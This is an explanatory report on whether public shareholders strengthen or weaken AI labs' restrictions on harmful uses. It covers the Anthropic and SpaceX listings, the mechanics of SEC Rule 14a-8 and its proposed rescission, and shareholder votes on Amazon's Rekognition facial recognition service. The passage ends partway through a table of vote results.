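# Whether public shareholders strengthen or weaken AI labs' restrictions on harmful uses

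## What the restrictions are and what changes when a lab sells shares to the public

AI labs are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Most labs forbid customers from using the models for some purposes, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Some labs also forbid mass surveillance, or weapons that pick and attack targets with no human decision. These rules are use restrictions, whether a lab publishes them in a policy or writes them into a contract with one customer.

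Until 2026, the specialist American labs belonged to their founders, their staff and a fairly small circle of private investors. In June of that year SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the lab xAI, sold shares on the stock market, and in November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did the same. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has filed draft papers for a listing. These companies now have, or may soon have, public shareholders, meaning people and funds that buy shares on an exchange and are not founders, executives or controlling holders.

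Public shareholders could weaken a lab's use restrictions because they want revenue and restrictions turn some of it away. They could also help preserve the restrictions by pressing managers to keep rules that prevent lawsuits and scandals. Both outcomes are plausible, and judging between them requires knowing where the rules are set out and what a shareholder can actually do about them.

### Where labs write their restrictions

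The most visible restrictions are in the usage policy, a public document that every customer accepts as a condition of access. Anthropic's Usage Policy bars customers from using its models to design weapons, carry out predictive policing or track people without their consent, among many other things. Management can change such a policy by publishing a new version, without the agreement of customers or shareholders. To enforce the policy, the lab runs automated filters on requests and answers, has staff investigate suspicious accounts, and can cut off offenders. Enforcement depends on the lab seeing how its model is used, and it sees much less when a government agency runs the model inside its own secure network. If a lab lets anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it has little more than a licence and the threat of a lawsuit to enforce its restrictions.

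A customer contract can tighten or relax the public policy for a single buyer. Anthropic reserves the right to write exceptions for selected government agencies, and this practice produced the best-known contract terms in the industry. The company would not let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its refusal led to an open dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Neither side can change a signed contract alone, so a lab cannot loosen one as quietly as it can edit the policy on its website. But contracts expire, and a large customer has a lot of leverage at renewal. The lab enforces the terms by suspending service or, in principle, by going to court. Most outsiders, including shareholders, never see the text.

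Safety frameworks apply a step earlier, when a lab releases a model. A framework is a lab's own rules about which dangerous abilities it will test for and which protections it must have before customers can use the model. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because its tests could not rule out that the model would be of real use to a novice. Anthropic's directors have had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body that elects a majority of the board and has no financial stake in the company.

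Labs largely check their own compliance with their frameworks, though that may be changing slightly. According to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Amodei also called for labs to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's stock-market filing the following month and concluded that Anthropic would give evaluators this access without waiting for other labs, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

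### What counts as stronger or weaker

A lab can tighten the wording of a restriction while halving the team that enforces it. Whether shareholders "strengthen" a restriction therefore depends on which part of it is meant, and three tests cover most of the parts.

On the wording test, a change strengthens a restriction if the rule covers more uses or fewer customers have exceptions. On the enforcement test, a change strengthens it if the lab becomes more likely to notice breaches and act on them. On the repeal test, a change strengthens it if more people must agree before the lab can drop the rule, or if dropping it would do them more harm. The opposite changes weaken the restriction.

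The tests can give different results. Suppose a lab wrote a ban on mass surveillance into its corporate charter, where only a formal vote could remove it, but also exempted its biggest government customer. The ban would be harder to repeal but narrower in scope, and averaging the two into one verdict would hide both changes. The evidence is also better for some tests than for others. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy, and corporate documents show who has the power to change what. Enforcement happens inside the company, so there is little record of it, and confident claims about it deserve some suspicion.

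Timing is weak evidence of cause. A lab that drops a ban a year after listing might have dropped it anyway, because a rival did or because a government pressured it. A stronger restriction also isn't necessarily better for the world. If a lab refuses a ministry's request and the ministry turns to a less careful supplier, the refusal passes all three tests but may do no good.

### What a share gives its holder

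An ordinary share gives its owner a vote, a claim on profits, the right to sell it, and some rights to sue, but no right to decide what the company's products are for.

Shareholders vote to elect directors, to approve or reject mergers and charter changes, and to express a view on other shareholders' proposals. Directors run the business or appoint the managers who do, and that includes setting the usage policy. So a shareholder who wants a ban on some use must persuade the directors or replace them. A share's voting power depends on its class. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each of its publicly traded shares has one vote, but the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the board.

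The claim on profits entitles shareholders to whatever dividends the directors choose to pay, plus a part of what remains if the company is wound up. A fast-growing lab usually pays no dividends, and Mowshowitz notes that buyers of Anthropic's shares should expect none. Their whole return then depends on selling the shares later for more than they paid. If the lab's restrictions lead it to refuse a contract, these shareholders care mainly about how the refusal changes other people's expectations of the company's future.

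Shareholders who sell affect the company only indirectly. When a holder sells on the exchange, another investor buys the share and the company's cash does not change. But if enough people want to sell, the price drops. Staff who are paid partly in shares become poorer, and the company has to sell a larger stake in itself the next time it raises money.

In a derivative suit, shareholders sue in the company's name, usually against its own directors, for harm the directors did to the company. In a securities suit, investors claim that the company misled them and that they lost money when the truth came out. A lab that advertises a restriction it does not enforce could in theory face either kind of suit. Shareholders can also ask to inspect certain internal records, often as a first step toward suing.

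### What listing adds

Shareholders in a private company have most of these rights too. Going public changes who the shareholders are, how much they know about the company, how easily they can sell their shares, and what they can put to a vote.

Disclosure begins before a company sells any shares, because it must first publish a prospectus that describes its business and risks. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a filing called Form S-1. After the sale, the company publishes regular financial reports. Mowshowitz could work out from Anthropic's S-1 that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, that it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and that its core business plan was to use AI to speed up the building of better AI. Outsiders could previously only guess at much of this.

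A prospectus is written for investors, so it concentrates on the risks to them. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti objects that the company wrote at such length about the risks to shareholders and very little about the risks to everyone else. He wants a second document for the public. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, in order to sound like a normal company, played down both the danger of the technology and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the wish to please investors affected what the company said before any of them had a vote. But neither critic shows that Anthropic changed its restrictions.

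Listing also produces a share price every trading day, which quickly and publicly shows how investors judge the company's latest actions. Prediction markets provided a crude version of this earlier. Mowshowitz reports that they marked Anthropic down by about 4% on its third-quarter revenue, weeks before the listing. Shareholders in a listed company can also sell at the price they see, whereas those in a private company generally have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* reported that when OpenAI filed its draft papers, it was also working on a tender offer, an organised buyback or resale that would let some investors cash out.

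When a lab goes public, its shareholders become more numerous and more scattered. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Someone with forty shares cannot call the chief executive, as a private lab's few backers can, and has little reason to study a usage policy. Large funds have the staff to study one, but they also hold shares in hundreds of other companies.

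The last change concerns the annual meeting. Private corporations also hold shareholder meetings, but federal voting rules require listed companies to send shareholders a proxy statement, which explains what they will vote on. One of those rules, Rule 14a-8, requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the statement. This is the only formal way for an ordinary shareholder to put a question about surveillance or weapons to all the others.

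### Which labs have public shareholders

Four of the largest AI developers have had public shareholders for years: Microsoft since 1986, Amazon since 1997, Google (now Alphabet) since 2004 and Facebook (now Meta) since 2012. Nearly all the evidence on how shareholders treat restrictions comes from these companies. They are imperfect proxies for a specialist lab because each earns most of its money from something other than selling AI models, so refusing an AI contract barely affects its financial results. Public investors already owned parts of private labs indirectly, because Alphabet and Amazon had bought stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft had one in OpenAI.

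SpaceX joined them on 12 June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*). It raised $75 billion by selling about 556 million shares at $135 each. According to Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026), the company now has a public balance sheet and quarterly disclosure, while its founder, Elon Musk, kept control.

Anthropic broke that record five months later. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million under an option. Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of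 shares privately at the same price. Those shares carry no vote, but a lab has good reason to listen to the companies that supply its chips and data centres anyway.

OpenAI remains private. It announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1, which lets the regulator review the documents before the public sees them and does not commit the company to listing. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

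Accounts differ on why OpenAI delayed going public. Altman told *Fortune* that it would be a bad time to do so "given everything happening with safety". Kitson blames sceptical markets and pressure from Anthropic's flotation. The flotation cannot be the whole explanation, since Altman had ruled out 2026 ten weeks before Anthropic's shares traded. But market worries came earlier. Ma recalls that OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay in June, and that a top consideration was the sharp fall in SpaceX's shares after their first jump. Safety and market concerns probably both contributed, though a chief executive would rather talk about safety.

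### Private investors press too

OpenAI's managers seem to believe that public shareholders would limit what they can do. When the company filed for an IPO, it said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). In September, Altman defended OpenAI's structure, part non-profit and part business, by saying the company must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

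OpenAI already has shareholders. It had raised $122 billion from private investors, more than either SpaceX or Anthropic raised from the public, at a valuation of $852 billion. It needs more money, and Kitson reports a quarterly operating loss of around $13.5 billion. In September the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Some of its backers were irritated, and analysts thought the valuation might have to drop again. An investor considering putting several billion dollars into a company in that position can ask for a great deal in private before investing.

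On this comparison, Anthropic, the listed lab, has more room to turn business away than the private one. It had $131 billion in hand before the sale, and the offering and the private placement raised about $117.6 billion more before fees. A fund that dislikes one of Anthropic's restrictions can sell its shares, but Anthropic keeps the money it raised. This advantage may not last, because the two sums together cover less than a third of the $800 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power. Unless revenue covers the rest, the company will have to raise more from investors.

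Private backers choose a lab knowing what it stands for, and a handful of them can agree to be patient in a way that thousands of public shareholders cannot. Staff at a listed lab can also see every day how its latest refusal affected the value of their shares. The overall effect on restrictions probably depends more on how badly a lab needs cash and who controls its board than on whether its shares are publicly traded. A listed lab should be compared with a private lab that has its own investors. That comparison is hard to make from the outside because what private backers ask for in a funding round seldom becomes public, whereas listed companies have public records of shareholder proposals and vote counts.

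## How a shareholder proposal works, and whether it will survive

Shareholder votes on surveillance and weapons leave a public record because Rule 14a-8 puts qualifying proposals on the ballot that every shareholder receives. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. By then most shareholders of large companies voted by proxy, using a form that lets someone else cast their votes at the meeting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a proposal left off the company's proxy form had little chance of passing. The SEC now wants to abolish the rule.

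### Filing, and the wait for new shareholders

A shareholder needs only a small stake to file a proposal. Under the SEC rule *Shareholder proposals*, they must have held voting shares worth at least $25,000 for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three, and must promise to keep them until the meeting. Shareholders cannot pool their shares to reach a threshold. Each person may file one proposal per meeting, of no more than 500 words including the argument for it. In most years, the proposal must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous proxy statement.

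For the newly listed labs, the required holding periods matter more than the required sums. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 302 shares are worth $25,000, but someone who first bought in the offering cannot file a proposal before November 2027. A buyer with 25 shares would have to wait until November 2029. Buyers in SpaceX's offering will have held their shares for one year in June 2027.

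### How companies keep proposals off the ballot

If a filing has a technical defect, such as missing proof of ownership, the company has 14 days to point it out and the shareholder then has 14 days to fix it. The rule also lists thirteen grounds for excluding a proposal. These include duplicating another proposal, asking for something the company has already substantially done, and concerning operations that make up less than 5% of the company's assets, earnings and sales, unless those operations are otherwise significant to the business. At a company the size of Microsoft or Alphabet, a single police or military contract would normally fall far below 5%, so the sponsor has to argue that it matters for other reasons.

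The exclusion most relevant to use restrictions covers proposals about a company's "ordinary business operations", which seem to include deciding what to sell and to whom. In 1951 SEC staff let the bus company Greyhound leave out a proposal to consider ending segregated seating in the South, because they did not think it a proper subject for shareholders. Almost two decades later, shareholders asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm, which the US was using in Vietnam. Dow cited both ordinary business and a ban on proposals promoting political causes. The staff agreed that Dow could exclude the proposal, without saying on which ground, and the shareholders took the SEC to court. The SEC later accepted that a proposal can fall outside ordinary business if it raises a sufficiently important social question, though companies still contest which proposals qualify.

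A company that wants to exclude a proposal must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before filing its proxy statement, and it has the burden of justifying them. For decades, companies also asked SEC staff for a "no-action letter", a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the proposal stayed off the ballot. The letters were not binding, but *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* (Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues) notes that when the staff disagreed with a company, the company usually printed the proposal rather than risk excluding it. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (Ising, Mueller and colleagues) reports that companies made more than 378 such requests in the 2025 season, when just over 800 proposals were submitted.

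### Why sponsors ask for a report instead of a ban

State law leaves the running of a company to its directors, so a proposal that orders them to drop a product or a customer is usually improper, and the company can exclude it. Under its rule, the SEC presumes that a recommendation or request is proper, so sponsors write requests. A request for a report also makes it harder for the company to argue that shareholders are trying to manage the business, and is probably easier for a cautious fund manager to support.

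*ES Risks and Shareholder Voice* (He, Kahraman and Lowry, 2023) classifies 1,658 environmental and social proposals that reached a vote at US companies. Of these, 866 asked for disclosure and 621 for a specific change. A sponsor worried about a lab's military customers would therefore typically ask for a report on how the lab checks what those customers do. If the sponsor wins the vote and the board complies, the report might expose weak enforcement or make a later repeal of the restriction more embarrassing, but it would not change the restriction's wording.

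### Negotiation, the vote and what follows

Sponsors generally talk to management before or after filing, and they withdraw the proposal if they get enough of what they want. He and colleagues treat a proposal's appearance on the ballot as a sign that these talks failed. Vote counts therefore understate what proposals achieve, because they leave out cases where the company made concessions before a vote.

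If the talks fail, the company prints the proposal in its proxy materials, usually with its own argument against it. The company must show the sponsor that argument at least 30 days before filing the materials. The sponsor then has to attend the meeting or send someone. A sponsor who fails to appear without good cause loses the right to submit proposals to that company for two years.

A board has no legal duty to carry out a shareholder proposal that wins a majority in an advisory vote. If the board ignores the result, shareholders may vote against directors at the next election, but that risk is small where founders or a trust choose the directors.

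A failed proposal can be resubmitted if it won enough support. The SEC's test covers votes on the same subject in the previous five years, and applies if the latest was within three years. A company may exclude the proposal if support in the latest vote was below 5% after one attempt, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. These percentages include all shareholders' votes, including those of the executives and founders the proposal is aimed at.

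Outside support, the share in favour among holders who are not insiders or controlling holders, corrects for this. Suppose every insider votes against. All the votes in favour then come from outsiders, so:

outside support = total support ÷ (1 − insiders' share of votes cast)

Take an invented company where a proposal wins 20% in total and insiders cast half the votes. Outside support is 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 40%. The same adjustment shows how much harder refiling becomes at such a company:

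| Earlier votes in five years | Total support needed to refile | Outside support needed if insiders cast half the votes, all against |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 10% |
| Two | 15% | 30% |
| Three or more | 25% | 50% |

Anthropic's founders have a narrow majority on general matters, so they could put sponsors of shareholder proposals at the company in roughly the position shown in the last column. They could also defeat any proposal.

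The formula needs the insiders' share of votes *cast*, which is usually higher than their share of votes held, because insiders nearly always vote and many small investors don't. If insiders at the invented company hold half the votes but only 80% of outside votes are cast, insiders cast about 56% of the total and outside support rises to 45%. If some insiders voted in favour, the formula overstates outside support. Campaigners like the figure because it is larger than the official one. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), for example, quotes a sponsor's figure of 56% support among non-insiders for a human rights assessment at Palantir.

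### Do the votes change anything?

Of the 1,658 proposals that He and colleagues studied, covering meetings from 2004 to 2016, only 15 passed. About a quarter of shareholder proposals on other subjects, mostly corporate governance, passed in the same period. Companies also rarely carried out proposals that had failed. The researchers checked every failed proposal with more than 40% support and found that only one had been implemented. They cite earlier work by Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, which found that companies implemented 3.2% of failed proposals.

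But the level of support for a losing proposal was a decent predictor of later trouble at the company. A study by He and colleagues matched mutual funds' votes with a database of news reports about environmental and social incidents, such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and complicity in human rights abuses. It controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the result does not simply reflect some companies always being worse. A rise of one standard deviation in fund support predicted 13% more incidents over the next year and 9% more over two or three years. The effect came from the quarter of proposals with the most support, and receiving a proposal did not by itself predict incidents. Over the following year, shares of companies with strongly supported proposals also lagged those of companies with weakly supported ones by about 0.3% a month.

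One of their examples is Valero Energy, an oil refiner. In 2011, 43% of the vote backed a request that the company report on how it was reducing accident risks. The researchers found no sign that Valero produced the report. In December 2012 the media reported that chemical exposure at its Memphis refinery had killed a subcontractor and severely burned two others.

A campaign that wins votes may also attract hostile coverage, which would raise the count of incidents even if the company's conduct had not changed. Share prices fell on the days of the incidents, so investors evidently thought the events were costly, which makes it less likely that coverage alone explains the result. Nobody has run the same test on AI misuse. The study still suggests that a surveillance proposal that wins many votes but fails deserves attention as information, even when the board does nothing about it.

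The study by He and colleagues also examined why proposals kept failing if they carried useful information. Funds with short investment horizons and funds friendly to management opposed them more often. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, support for environmental proposals rose, most of all among these funds. A serious scandal over the misuse of an AI model might shift votes in the same way, but only after the harm had occurred.

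Private pressure has a better record. In *Active Ownership*, Karakaş, Dimson and Li (2015) studied 2,152 attempts by one large institutional investor to change practices at 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. Each attempt was a sequence of contacts on one issue, and it counted as a success if the company made the change. The investor succeeded in 18% of attempts overall, but in only 13% of those on environmental and social issues, compared with 24% of those on governance. Successful attempts took nearly a year and a half on average. In the year after the first contact, share returns at companies that made the change were 7.1% higher than at comparable firms, and the market did not react to failed attempts.

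The 7.1% is weaker evidence than it looks because the investor chose its targets, and companies with the room and capacity to improve were more likely to agree. Some of them might have done well anyway. A company is also more likely to agree to a request that costs it little, and giving up a defence contract can cost a lot. But environmental and social requests succeeded more often when the company's reputation was at stake and when the investor worked with others, and both conditions could hold at an AI lab.

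Companies probably listen more closely in private to an investor who can threaten a public vote. If so, abolishing Rule 14a-8 would also weaken private engagement, which therefore couldn't fully replace proposals. Neither study tests this, though it matters a great deal for judging what the SEC now wants to do.

### How the SEC withdrew

In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned in a speech whether advisory proposals are proper under Delaware law. The Congressional Research Service reports that he expressed "high confidence" that SEC staff would let companies exclude them if a lawyer's opinion supported the argument that they are not.

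On 17 November 2025, SEC staff stopped judging most exclusions of shareholder proposals for the 2026 season, citing a backlog after the government shutdown. They still reviewed claims that a proposal was improper under state law. A company could still get a "no objection" letter by asserting that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, but the staff did not check the assertion. On 14 August 2026 they stopped responding altogether. Keel, May and colleagues argue in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that this changed little, because the staff had issued the no-objection letters without reviewing the company's legal case.

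After the SEC stepped back from reviewing exclusions, companies included a larger share of shareholder proposals. By 15 June 2026 they had included 66% of known proposals, up from 59% a year earlier, according to Reuters figures in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026). Six sponsors sued over exclusions, and a federal court in Massachusetts ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal. SEC chair Paul Atkins called the season a "proof of concept" for settling these disputes without his staff, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026).

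Lewis and colleagues, who petitioned the SEC on behalf of investors that use the rule, interpret the same season differently. They argue that companies printed proposals they could have excluded because they feared a court would rule against them, and that companies would exclude more if the system became permanent. They also contend that companies judged small shareholders less likely to sue, and that proposals on the risks of AI did worse because there was no staff guidance on the subject. The overall inclusion rate can't settle either claim, because it could rise even if an AI proposal from a small religious order were excluded.

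On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. A companion change to Rule 14a-4(c) would affect another way for shareholders to get proposals to a vote. At present, a shareholder can raise a proposal at the meeting itself and send separate voting materials to the other owners. If the shareholder sends them to holders of enough votes to pass the proposal, the company may not automatically vote the proxies it has collected against the proposal, so in practice it has to put the proposal on its own ballot. Two unions used this method to get five advisory proposals to a vote at the coal company Warrior Met Coal in 2024.

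Under the new version, a company could leave such a proposal off its ballot and still vote the proxies against it. The company would have to describe the proposal briefly, disclose how it plans to vote, and provide a box that shareholders can tick to withhold their votes, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). A single box could cover several proposals. Most people don't tick boxes on forms, so management would gain a large block of votes by default.

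### The arguments over abolishing the rule

The SEC's main argument concerns its legal authority. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act lets it regulate how companies ask for proxies, but Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that Congress never authorised it to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on, and that this power belongs to the states. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) adds that a federal rule has stopped states and companies from developing their own arrangements. Atkins also denies that the aim is to silence shareholders, since states could still provide for proposals.

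Opponents answer that the rule began as a disclosure rule. If a company knows that a shareholder will raise a proposal and asks for proxies without mentioning it, the company is withholding information from the other shareholders. In 1947 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule. The advocacy group Better Markets relied on decades of court rulings in its comments to the SEC, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts in move to end shareholder votes* (2026). The disclosure argument is convincing for the basic duty to print a proposal, but less so for the long list of permitted and forbidden subjects later added to it, because that list does resemble federal corporate law.

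The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026). McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit. The cost is trivial for a company the size of Anthropic, but it may matter to smaller ones. Critics of the rule care more about the proposals' subjects than their cost. Ising and colleagues note that ten sponsors filed a substantial majority of the proposals in 2025, and complain that many proposals have little to do with shareholder value.

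McRitchie's evidence of benefits includes a study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, which linked passing a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in returns. He also cites proxy access, which lets large shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot and which spread from 6 companies to about 800. These examples are a good defence of the rule as a whole, but they are weak evidence about proposals on surveillance or weapons, which almost never pass. The finding that votes on failed proposals predict later incidents is better evidence for those. Rescinding the rule would remove much of that information, along with the pressure on companies.

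The public comment period closed on 20 November 2026. As of early December, the rule remains in force and the SEC has not taken a final vote. McRitchie thinks a vote could come before the 2027 annual meeting season. Opponents are asking Congress to intervene.

### What state law would leave

Without the rule, a shareholder's access to the ballot would depend on the state where the company is incorporated and on the company's bylaws, which boards can often change without a shareholder vote.

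Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic and of most listed American companies, has not settled whether an advisory proposal is a proper subject for a shareholder meeting. Its best-known case, *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), concerned a binding bylaw that would have made a company reimburse challengers in some board elections. The state's supreme court held that shareholders could properly vote on such a bylaw, but that this one would be unlawful because it might force directors to pay when doing so would breach their duties. A bylaw that banned all sales to armed forces could fail for the same reason. So if Delaware's courts or legislature ruled out advisory proposals, shareholders who care about use restrictions might have very little left to propose.

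A 2025 Texas law lets eligible companies require shareholders who propose anything other than a board candidate to have held $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of the voting stock, for at least six months. The sponsor must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The $1 million minimum is forty times the federal threshold for shares held one year, and the mailing would be expensive. Ising and colleagues consider it unclear how far Rule 14a-8, while it remains in force, overrides state law. SpaceX is a Texas corporation and has its own shareholder rules.

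Companies can also keep proposals voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* a week after the SEC's announcement. The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. Support for the rule therefore extends beyond progressive investors, and the settlement is a small example of a proposal working through negotiation. But it covers only one company for a little over a year. Investors who bought in Anthropic's offering have no such promise while they wait to qualify, and if the SEC rescinds the rule before November 2027, they will never have had the federal right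 to file.

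## Shareholder votes on facial recognition and police surveillance

Since 2019, Amazon's shareholders have voted repeatedly on how governments and other customers use its surveillance technology. Most of the argument was about Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can search a collection of photographs for a matching face. Amazon launched it in 2016, and police in Florida and Oregon tried it. According to Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, Amazon has a single class of shares with one vote each. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, therefore could not defeat a proposal on his own. By contrast, one family owns about two-thirds of Thomson Reuters, which sells data to US immigration authorities.

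### A ban and a study, 2019

In November 2018, 114 investors managing a combined $2.6 trillion or more wrote to Amazon asking for a proper discussion of their concerns. They complained that the company avoided such discussions and so drove shareholders to file proposals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders to present slate of proposals at Amazon annual meeting*. Two of the proposals for the next meeting were about Rekognition.

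The first proposal asked Amazon's board to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies unless it concluded from independent evidence that the technology did not contribute to civil and human rights violations. Its sponsors pointed out that when a reporter asked an Amazon executive in 2018 about red lines in defence work, she answered, "We have not drawn any lines there". The second proposal asked only for an independent study of the risks. Amazon tried to keep both off the ballot, but in April 2019 the SEC said it had to allow a vote, as WTVR's *Amazon wins facial recognition vote* (2019) reported.

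In Amazon's *DEF 14A*, the proxy statement for the meeting, the board replied that nobody should ban a new technology because of its potential misuse. It said that customers already had to accept a policy against illegal and harmful uses, and that in more than two years Amazon had received no reports of the harm the sponsors described. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the policy worked, because someone whom the police wrongly matched to a photograph would rarely know which company's software they had used, and so could hardly complain to Amazon.

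Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2019) reports 8.3 million votes for the ban and 328.2 million against, or 2.5% support. The proposal for a study received 28.2%, about eleven times as much, even though the ban would have let the board resume sales once it had satisfactory evidence. This is about as clean a comparison of a ban with a study as the record offers, because both proposals concerned the same product, the same shareholders voted on them on the same day, and the board opposed both.

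Investors may have disliked losing government customers, or they may have thought such decisions belonged to management. The vote doesn't show which. Either way, the proposed ban's 2.5% fell short of the 3% the SEC then required to refile a proposal after one attempt. The sponsors of the study proposal could refile the next year.

### Why Amazon paused police use in 2020

On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using Rekognition for one year. At its annual meeting two weeks earlier, a proposal for a report on customers' use of surveillance technology had won 32.1% of the vote. SOC Investment Group (2020), which works with union pension funds, put support among outside shareholders at 40.4%. The timing suggests a possible connection, and the proposal's sponsors could reasonably have claimed some credit for the pause.

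But the result was only about four points higher than the year before. A proposal for a report on food waste won the same 32.1% at the same meeting, up from 25.9% in 2019. The board therefore had no particular reason to see the surveillance vote as a revolt. The meeting took place two days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Large investors usually vote in advance, so most had probably voted before the protests began.

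The protests explain the timing much better than the votes do, because three companies acted within four days. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive told Congress in a letter about racial justice that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon's pause came two days later. On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell the technology to US police departments and would not until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Neither IBM nor Microsoft had been through a series of shareholder votes like Amazon's. Even the investors campaigning at Amazon attributed its pause to the movement against police brutality and bias in criminal justice, in a proposal listed in the database of an investor network, the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI).

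Research on bias, as well as protests against the police, probably led the companies to restrict facial recognition. In January 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Amazon's system misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 31% of the time but made no such errors for lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed their method and kept selling the system. Microsoft took the problem more seriously. Smith said in April 2019 that the company had turned down a Californian police agency because the technology would wrongly flag too many women and members of minorities. Microsoft's 2020 announcement therefore partly described what it was already doing.

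Amazon's employees had also objected early. According to the 2019 proposal, 450 had joined the demand to halt government sales, and the sponsors warned that the company might lose staff over the issue. Amazon kept selling to police for well over a year after that, so evidently neither employee pressure, the bias findings nor the 28% vote was enough on its own. They may still have mattered by June 2020, because Amazon's managers then knew the objections well and could act within days.

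Amazon said it paused because Congress appeared ready to regulate facial recognition and a year might give it time to write suitable rules. That explanation is plausible for the original pause. In May 2019, the month of Amazon's first vote, San Francisco had banned police and other city departments from using the technology, as AP's *Amazon rejects facial recognition, climate change proposals* noted, and Amazon had published its own proposals for regulation that February. But Congress passed no such law, and Amazon still extended the pause until further notice in May 2021, eight days before shareholders were due to vote on two more surveillance proposals. The coming vote may have had some influence, but Amazon offered little explanation, and ending the pause would have been awkward even without a vote.

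The restriction also cost Amazon little. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known police users, paid the company about $7 a month for its searches. A similar scandal might not lead an AI lab to give up a defence contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The pause strengthened Amazon's restrictions by the wording test, since it excluded customers the company had previously served. It did little by the repeal test, because Amazon can lift the pause whenever it likes. The pause is also much narrower than the ban shareholders had rejected. Under Amazon's service terms, it applies to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. According to PRI's record of the later proposal, it was unclear whether the pause covered other government agencies. In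 January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons.

Amazon's managers therefore adopted part of a restriction about a year after 97.5% of votes were cast against it. In this case, once circumstances changed, management was willing to go further than most shareholders had been.

### Later votes at Amazon

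After 2019, the sponsors asked for reports. One 2020 proposal, set out in Open MIC's *Amazon customer due diligence resolution 2020* (2020), asked for a report on customer checks modeled on the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. It left Amazon to decide whether to adopt them. With such checks, a company selling high-risk technology could look into a buyer's human rights record and likely use of the product before the sale. This would be a real change in enforcement, because Amazon's policy depended heavily on catching misuse afterwards.

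The percentages below leave out abstentions. Amazon counts these as votes against, which lowers its official figures slightly.

| Year | Request | Support | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Halt government sales of facial recognition unless the board finds no harm to rights | 2.5% | about 3% |
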